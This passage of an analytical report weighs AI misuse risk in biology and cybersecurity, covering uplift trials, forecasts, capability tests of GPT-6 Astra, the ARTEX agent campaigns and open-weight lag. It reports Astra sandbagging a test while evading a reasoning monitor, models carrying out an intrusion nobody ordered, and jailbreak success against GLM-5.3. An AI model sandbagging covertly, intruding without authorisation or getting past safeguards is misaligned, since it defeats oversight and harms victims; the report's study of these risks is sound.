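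Another test simulated a well-equipped automated laboratory. The model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once it had started. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring generality, because the model has to design, troubleshoot and persist until it finishes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would cause concern.

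Anthropic has been less sure about its own models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version for general use. In June, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic added that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

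Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models it released in November. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The underlying model is the same, so the two differ in what Anthropic lets each customer do with it.

OpenAI is also making general and specialised models harder to tell apart. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), a safety report on a life sciences model, covers the same four design tests as Astra's. A language model adapted to biology could combine much of the breadth of a general system with the skill of a specialised one.

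### Trials with novices in a laboratory

A model's answers are dangerous only if someone can act on them. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who don't. The most rigorous trials assign participants to the two groups at random, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest and longest in-person trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. Together, the core tasks resembled making a virus from scratch. About half of the participants could use only the internet, including search engines and YouTube. The others could also use the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

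AI did not help more people finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, reports that 5.2% of the AI group (four of 77 people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five of 76). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four.

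There were signs of a smaller benefit. Active Site reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures. This is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the same people produced all the results, and someone who does well on one measure is likely to do well on others. In a statistical model that accounted for partial progress, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

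So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, which would double the completion rate. A trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

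The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. If mid-2025 models had turned most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, the trial would have shown it.

Novices benefited far more on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, using several sets of biology questions relevant to security. The AI group was about four times as accurate. It also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results, even though the models had safeguards.

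The contrast between the two studies suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025, according to a METR post by one of the laboratory trial's researchers (METR, 2026). Models were therefore at expert level on such questions before the trial began, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish. An even higher score on similar questions would be weak evidence that novices could now finish.

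Later models may help more for other reasons, such as reading photographs better or managing a long project. The trial tested models that were over a year old when Astra came out, so its result may not apply to Astra. It also did not study experts, whom AI might help most with design.

### What experts think the risk is

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

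The experts thought safeguards could undo most of this increase. With strong protections on AI models and mandatory checks on synthetic DNA orders, their median estimate fell to about 0.4%. If each annual rate stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline, 14% with the new abilities, and 4% with both the abilities and safeguards.

A fivefold increase based largely on a test result deserves some scepticism. Given o3's performance in 2025, the virology condition was probably met or nearly met within months of the forecast. The trial gives the experts a reason to lower their estimate if they assumed that a model with such a score would also make novices competent in the laboratory, but much less reason if they were thinking more about help for people who already have some training.

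*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead bases its estimate on how many people are capable of an attack. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a moderately complex virus by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic of this kind.

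Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed this estimate reached similar medians, though with high uncertainty. Researchers can test the estimate's main assumption, which is an advantage over the institute's forecast. In the Active Site trial, even the top of the rough confidence interval was below 10 points. The participants were novices, so a trial with science graduates and current models would be a better test. The same analysis gives higher damages for new viruses, and judging how likely they are would take evidence about design, not troubleshooting.

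### What test scores cannot show

In most written tests, someone has already noticed what went wrong, described it clearly and left out irrelevant details. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, points out that real work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss these difficulties. A novice may also fail to notice the one detail the model would need.

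Physical skill is a separate problem, because a person can know exactly what to do and still contaminate a sample. Practice helps, but reading about the technique helps only up to a point. A robot or an automated laboratory could replace some of this skill, so the simulated laboratory test is worth watching, although a simulation leaves out many of the things that go wrong with real equipment.

Test scores also don't measure whether someone can obtain the necessary materials. Participants in the Active Site trial worked in a legal, already equipped laboratory. An attacker would have to find a place to work and get supplies without arousing suspicion, so the trial may overestimate what a lone novice could achieve.

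Trial participants may differ from real attackers in persistence, which could bias the results in either direction. A paid volunteer or a curious student may give up on a boring task that a committed terrorist would repeat for a year. But an angry person who likes the idea of an attack may lose interest after the third failed experiment. No trial can recruit real attackers to measure this. A model that keeps encouraging its user and suggesting the next step might also affect persistence as much as knowledge.

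A model could also deliberately score badly on a test. In one experiment, OpenAI researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrongly. For Sol, the figure was nearly 100%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

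Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and there is no evidence that it held back on the biological design tests. But a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models, which were worse at hiding what they were doing. Laboratory experiments on a model's designs don't fully solve this problem, since a model could submit bad designs on purpose. Developers can partly address it by training a model to do its best on the task and checking whether its score jumps.

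## Computer attacks: what changed when models could work alone

Someone making a biological weapon needs a laboratory and hands-on skill, however good their AI system is. A computer attack happens entirely in software, from finding a weakness to stealing the data, so a capable enough model could do the whole job. That makes computer security the best place to check whether harm increases sharply once a system no longer needs human help.

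### From single tasks to whole operations

The first language models helped hackers with single tasks, such as drafting a fake email or explaining a piece of code. The hacker still had to plan the attack and combine the results. The models then improved quickly. Parameter's *OpenAI warns new AI models could enable zero day exploits* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of security challenges rose from 27% to 76% in the three months to November 2025.

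That same month, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had largely automated. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The model also made mistakes that a human spy would be unlikely to make, sometimes claiming to have login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not check its percentages.

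Those percentages matter because skilled labour limits how many targets a group can attack. If people do a share *h* of the work, the same staff can run 1/*h* times as many operations. That is five times as many at 80% automation, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies a group's reach tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90%. The number of operations rises without a sudden jump, but very steeply near full automation, until it is limited by something else, such as the cost of computing or the supply of worthwhile targets.

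OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models rose over the same period. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models might be able to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol was also "High". Astra's "Critical" rating followed on 1 September, less than ten months after Anthropic's report.

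### What the tests of Astra measured

OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because models had become too good at them. The newer tests differ mainly in how likely the model is to have seen the answers before. The table gives results from OpenAI and from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release. The security vendor Penligent collected the percentages in the first three rows from OpenAI's launch materials.

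| Test | What the model had to attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in one part of a web browser | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in a wider range of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 programs like those OpenAI uses internally, nearly all with flaws not yet public | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
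| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 10 long operations with many stages | 27% | 59% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative result. OpenAI cautions that Astra's earlier exposure to the flaws may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. This would still help a criminal whose target had not installed updates, but it is not evidence that the model can find new flaws.

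To get around this problem, OpenAI built the internal version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, compared with 100% on ExploitBench, but the two tests probably count success differently. ExploitBench gives full marks if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and some credit for partial progress. For the newer set, OpenAI reports how often the model succeeded completely. That figure is presumably an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and so the attempts are not independent. But the difference in scoring could account for much of the gap.

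The comparison with Sol is more informative. Astra did about 1.3 times as well as Sol on the old flaws and 3.4 times as well on the new ones. During the second test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Still, the sample is small, with 20 flaws in one part of one kind of program.

### Trials on protected software

OpenAI's most important evidence came from trials run by its own security experts. When people use AI to look for flaws, an expert normally suggests where the model should look and steers it away from dead ends. In these trials, the experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas. Astra was given a goal, the target's source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

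Astra had a working attack against a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial on a well-protected operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws and use one of them to gain full control from an ordinary account.

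Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but neither it nor Sol solved any of the seven in the top difficulty group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place). In a browser challenge that Astra solved, Irregular had switched off a protection that ordinary users have, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's computer.

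Test conditions may explain the difference. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet, whereas OpenAI let Astra use the web and work for days if needed. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Either way, the "Critical" rating involves some judgement, because OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and its published trials describe a browser and an operating system. The results make a much lower rating hard to defend, but they do not show that Astra can break into every target.

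### Whole operations improved more than single skills

Irregular also tested single skills and complete operations separately, which is relevant to whether working alone makes a difference. Astra averaged 100% success at simulated network attacks, compared with Sol's 94%, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. On long operations, where the model had to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures, Astra averaged 59%, more than double Sol's 27%.

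When a task has many steps, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 88% of the time completes the task without human help 28% of the time. Raising the success rate at each step to 95% raises the completion rate to 60%, and raising it to 99% brings the completion rate to 90%. Models can therefore reach the top score on a test of single skills while their ability to work alone is still improving quickly.

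The models' ability to avoid detection hardly changed. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. A model that can break into systems but is often detected is still dangerous, though mainly to organizations that don't respond to security alerts.

CyScenarioBench is also the closest published test to OpenAI's second "Critical" condition, in which a model is given a general goal and plans and runs a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Astra completed nine of the ten operations at least once, so it can carry out a long plan. But completing a prepared scenario is easier than inventing a new strategy against a well-defended target, and Irregular's results on hardened targets suggest that Astra could not yet invent such strategies reliably.

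### An attack tool that spread in three months

The clearest change in real attacks came from software that anyone could connect to a model. In July 2026 a Chinese developer published ARTEX, a program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user supplies a target and a goal, and AI agents choose and carry out the steps. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), attackers adopted it within weeks. Traces of it appeared in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October. The developer stopped publishing the code on 8 October, but more than 12,000 copies already existed.

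A state-aligned group ran the largest known campaign with ARTEX. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Microsoft found the group, which it calls Storm-0940, had been breaking into organisations in fields from defence to energy since September. The group also compromised ConnectWise, a company whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. Breaking into a supplier like this can give an attacker a way into many of its customers.

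Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, but this mattered less than it would have for a human team. Suppose a team has time to attack 20 organisations and gets into 30% of them, which gives it six victims. If software lets the same team attack 400, it gets 20 victims even if only 5% of the attempts work. The campaign was worse than the one Anthropic described a year earlier mainly because it had hundreds of targets rather than about 30.

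Criminals did the same. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group that began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that had used it by late November, some linked to the Chinese and North Korean states. All six were using it to speed up work they already did.

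People still had a part in these attacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) says that attacks are "not yet fully autonomous", because humans choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports a former White House cyber chief's warning that autonomous attacks are already here. The two statements may describe the same events. Software now does most of the work between human decisions, and whether that counts as autonomous depends on how important one considers those decisions.

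### Did the number of attacks rise?

Security companies call what followed "Black October". *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 firms that respond to attacks, sell technology or insure against losses. Most said breaches rose dramatically in October, and many estimated the rise at 30% to 100%. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Requests to investigate suspected breaches tripled at Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google.

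This is good evidence that something changed, but only a rough measure of how much. Some firms compared October with the same month in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. Security companies also gain when people are afraid. Some requests to investigate may be false alarms, which Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, lists among the things wearing defenders down. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that not all security companies agree about the surge. Even so, it would take a lot of false alarms to explain why so many firms in several countries ran short of staff in the same month.

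Counts of "AI-assisted" attacks are weaker evidence. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, found that they had nearly doubled in a year. *Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar 2026'da küresel çapta yüzde 56 arttı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026, in Turkish) gives IBM's figure for 2026, a 56% rise to more than a quarter of all deliberate attacks. But attackers now use AI for the same reasons that office workers do, so these counts can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't. If there were 1,000 attacks in both years and the number involving AI went from 167 to 260, that would be a 56% rise with no additional attacks. Definitions also vary widely. The report that CBS News covered linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, but that could mean that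 AI ran the attack or that it corrected the spelling in the ransom note.

Incidents in which agents cause harm without an attacker, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models, need a separate count. Including them among attacks would exaggerate how many criminals and spies are at work. They still show what models can do, because the OpenAI models carried out a complete intrusion that nobody had ordered, while the states and criminals using ARTEX were still supervising theirs.

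The number of recorded attacks could also fall while the danger grows. The Canadian agency observes that much of the present activity is "noisy" enough for skilled defenders to notice, which fits Astra's mediocre scores for evasion. It expects future attacks to be more selective and harder to detect.

### Did attacks become faster or more severe?

The evidence on speed is clearer. In several cases, Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to having privileged access, the kind an administrator has, in under three hours. IBM puts the average time to find and contain a breach at 247 days, roughly 2,000 times as long. This overstates the usual gap, because it compares some of the fastest attacks with an average response, but an organisation that holds a meeting before disconnecting a server may well be too late. A talented human team could also move this quickly against one victim, but doing so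 repeatedly, against hundreds of organisations at once, used to take a great many people.

Severity is harder to judge. IBM's estimate of the average cost of a breach rose 12% in a year to a record $4.99 million, a modest change compared with the rise in the number of attacks, but it is hard to judge the worst cases from an average. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about as much as 1,200 average breaches cost. The size of a theft depends on what the victim was holding as well as on the attacker's tools, so this theft does not prove that AI made attacks more severe. If AI did play a large part, the theft would count as catastrophic under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets the threshold for a single incident at $1 billion. The loss was still far below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

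American government bodies were attacked too. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, lists recent breaches at agencies including the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the FBI and the CIA, though AI was not necessarily behind all of them. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed on 1 December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools like ARTEX, but would not say how many agencies were affected.

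Some of the disruption came from researchers who were trying to help. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old, unnoticed flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. A flaw that has been harmless for years because nobody knew about it becomes urgent once somebody does, and AI can now find many such flaws in a short time.

OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophe include an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. Theft from one exchange comes closest to the third, though an exchange is not the banking system. Most of what happened in October was an unusually large amount of a familiar kind of harm.

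### Familiar methods, different attackers

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that these tools let attackers hit more organisations, faster, and try more ways in, but do not change the methods attackers use or the flaws they target. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises studies released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which also found greater speed and scale but no replacement for existing methods. In the debate about AGI, this counts as misuse that is worse in degree.

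There is at least one reported exception to CISA's statement that the tools do not change which flaws attackers target. According to Greig, Amazon found that Chinese hackers had used a similar tool, Cairn, while breaking into several Asian universities, and had alledgedly used it to find a previously unknown flaw. If so, CISA's statement was already slightly out of date when it appeared. Skilled hackers have always found new flaws, so this is still a familiar kind of event, but it would be a different kind of problem if many unskilled people could find them whenever they liked.

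A change in who can attack may matter more than any new method. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Amodei fears that AI will break the link between ability and motive in biology, and sub-AGI systems have apparently started to break it in computing. However, most of the groups that Microsoft named were experienced, so the public evidence that skilled attackers are doing more is stronger than the evidence that beginners can do things they couldn't do before.

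### Autonomy within one field

The order of events fits poorly with the expectation that harm will follow a declaration of AGI or a developer's rating. Models rated "High" had been available since February, several months before attacks surged in October. In between, somebody packaged the ability in a form that others could copy. The surge came the month after Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" on 3 September, but the agencies blame tools like ARTEX, which had been public since July, rather than one new model.

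The surge resembles the worm example, in which harm jumps even though ability rises smoothly. Firms that respond to attacks went from keeping up to turning victims away within a few weeks. Attackers needed a system that could connect the stages of an intrusion well enough to run unattended, but it did not have to be good at office work or anything else outside computing.

Within computing, sub-AGI systems already supply skills their users lack, work on many targets at once and change their approach when it fails. Much of what people fear from AGI may therefore arrive one field at a time. These systems are still far narrower than an AGI, which protects people from some harms, since a hacking tool can't run a police force or grow a virus.

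### What limited release hides

This evidence doesn't show what would happen if everyone had Astra's full abilities, because almost nobody has them. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. The Astra scores it published reflect the access it gives to approved defenders, not the version ordinary customers use. A criminal with an ordinary account faces refusals and monitoring that the tests left out.

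Suppose analysts think unrestricted access to such a model is equally likely to carry a 50% or a 5% annual chance of a major disaster. After three months of unrestricted access without a disaster, they should lower their probability that the higher figure is correct from 50% to 46%. If safeguards had blocked nine-tenths of the risk during those months, they should lower it only to 49.6%. Three months without a disaster while the model is restricted are therefore almost no evidence that it would be safe without the restrictions.

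The same caution applies to damage that has already begun. Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access to the cloud systems of many organisations, and a spy with such access may wait months before using it, or use it without anyone noticing. Nobody will know how much damage the autumn's attacks did until investigators find out what the intruders took and whether they have gone.

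## Whether defences and limits on access can keep up

So far, only OpenAI and the defenders it approves have had access to Astra's full hacking ability. Similar ability is unlikely to stay restricted, because other developers will catch up and some of them publish their models. An AGI's abilities could spread in the same way, and the harm would then depend largely on how much defenders had fixed before attackers got access.

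### The offence-defence balance

Attackers and defenders often end up with much the same AI, so the offence-defence balance depends on which side benefits more when both use more of it.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple mathematical models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, when attackers and defenders both invest more, this favours attackers at low levels of investment but defenders once investment is high enough.

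As a simplified example of how this can happen in software, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one flaw. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
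|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Near certainty |
| 50% | 25 | Near certainty |
| 90% | 9 | Near certainty |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The more thoroughly both sides search, the larger the share of attackers' finds that defenders have already fixed. In this example, that share passes half once each side finds more than 50% of the flaws. But attackers may need only one flaw, so the program isn't reasonably safe until defenders find nearly all of them.

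Attackers and defenders who use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first. This is the main argument for giving defenders a model early. A better model may later find flaws that both sides missed, and searching first will again be an advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that such effects may help people understand AI that essentially scales up existing capabilities. The attacks of October 2026 mostly scaled up existing capabilities too. An AGI that invented a new type of attack would fit the models less well, because defenders can't search thoroughly for a weakness that nobody has thought of.

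### What defenders have fixed so far

The web browser Firefox is one of the best-documented cases. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the stronger model and better techniques for steering AI models and filtering out false leads.

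Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in the autumn an OpenAI model found 81 more flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Some may have been in new code, but the number suggests that the spring searches fell far short of the bottom row of the table. Most software projects also lack Firefox's professional security team and early access to the best models.

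### When a fix helps attackers

Software makers can send a fix to millions of people within days, but the fix may reveal the flaw. Firefox's code is public, so a fix becomes visible to anyone before the update containing it reaches users. Security researchers call the time between the two the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could do this for Firefox. They used GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, and gave it only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

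Those figures understate how hard the experiments were to run. Preparation and early trials brought the total cost above $100,000, and the attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

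Keeping source code private gives only limited protection. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and 8 from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If fixes appear evenly through the week and every user gets each one in the next update, an attack that takes 48 hours to build would be ready before the update for 71% of fixes, and one that takes 12 hours would be ready for 93%. With daily updates, those figures would fall to zero and 50%. In practice, users often install updates late, so attackers usually have longer.

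Human attackers already move fast. They began exploiting a serious flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, one day after its disclosure in September, according to Arghire's *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026), which does not attribute the attacks to AI. The PHP flaws that alarmed European governments in October left defenders even less time. Two critical ones leaked before fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

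### Why biology takes longer to defend

Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer than sending out a software update. Scientists have to identify the pathogen, then design and test a vaccine, and factories have to make enough for everyone. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was very fast by historical standards. An outbreak that doubled every ten days would grow about a thousandfold in the first 100 days.

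Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for signs of an outbreak. These measures could be ready before an attack, but they take money, and AI can speed up the construction and manufacturing only so much. Checks on orders of synthetic DNA, one of the safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, are quicker to introduce.

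Attackers also move more slowly in biology than in computing, because they need a laboratory and because AI's skill at biological design barely improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Defenders may therefore get more warning, but they need it, because a six-month head start that is long for a browser maker is very short for a vaccine programme.

### How long the head start lasts

The head start is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates of its length vary with the ability and the models compared.

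Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level in hacking with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was about four months on single tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, although AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. If the second figure is right, open-weight models are further behind in the ability to work alone, which made the biggest difference in Irregular's tests of Astra.

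The overall gap between open-weight and closed models looks shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so the short overall lag is not new. Applying it directly to hacking would be a mistake.

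If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model will match Astra's hacking ability around March or April 2027. But the lag could change, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will keep up with the large jumps of April 2026. GLM-5.3 provides some evidence, since its weights came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues regard the two models as similar in their ability to build complete attacks alone. This doesn't contradict the six-to-seven-month estimate, because GLM-5.3 may be similar to Mythos Preview without matching it.

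Defenders can't use all of their head start. Suppose a software company waits one month for access to a new model, spends two months searching its products and one month writing and testing fixes, and its customers take two months to install them. The whole process takes six months, which just fits into a lag of six and a half. With a lag of three months, the company would only have finished searching when attackers got the same ability. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year would be too late in either case.

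AGI could shorten the time needed to find and fix security flaws to days. It would do less to shorten other delays, such as a hospital's wait until it can safely switch off a machine to install a fix. AGI could also increase rivals' lag behind the first company to build it. If that company used AGI to do research twice as fast, a rival six months behind would be missing what used to be a year of progress. But the rival would still reach AGI eventually, and a misuser would not need the newest version to attack a target that has no defence against an older one.

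Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI systems within a year. If that remained true, someone with a good gaming computer could run an AGI about a year after the first company did, though not thousands of copies of it.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

When a developer finds that criminals are using its online service, it can close their accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. These options depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. Once people download the weights, they can copy them, share them and run them in private. A developer that changes its mind can then only stop handing out new copies, as with the 12,000 copies of ARTEX.

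Anyone with the weights can usually retrain the model to remove its refusals, but simpler techniques often work. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, but outside tests of the previous version also found weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

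As a precaution, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before others, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This early access helps those partners, but the lead time is short compared with the years the weights will remain in circulation.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone attacking hundreds of targets might accept that for about a seventieth of Claude's price.

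Open-weight models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can examine how the models work. Hugging Face's investigators used an open-weight model when commercial models refused to help them.

### Theft

All estimates of the head start assume that nobody steals the closed model. A thief who copied its weights would immediately have the same access to its abilities as the developer, and nobody could monitor how the thief used them. If the theft happened before release, attackers could have the model before most defenders did.

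The risk of theft rises with the number of companies that have such a model, because attackers need to succeed only at the least secure one. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%.

OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and has tightened access to them. A copied file is useless without the key, but OpenAI has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and some employees and systems need access. A dishonest employee may therefore be as serious a threat as an outside hacker.

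A government that stole an AGI would probably keep it secret, since publishing it would help its rivals. This would limit the number of new attackers, but defenders might not learn that their head start had ended. If a thief published the weights, defenders would lose their head start over all attackers, and the situation would then be the same as after an open-weight release.

### Refusals and filters

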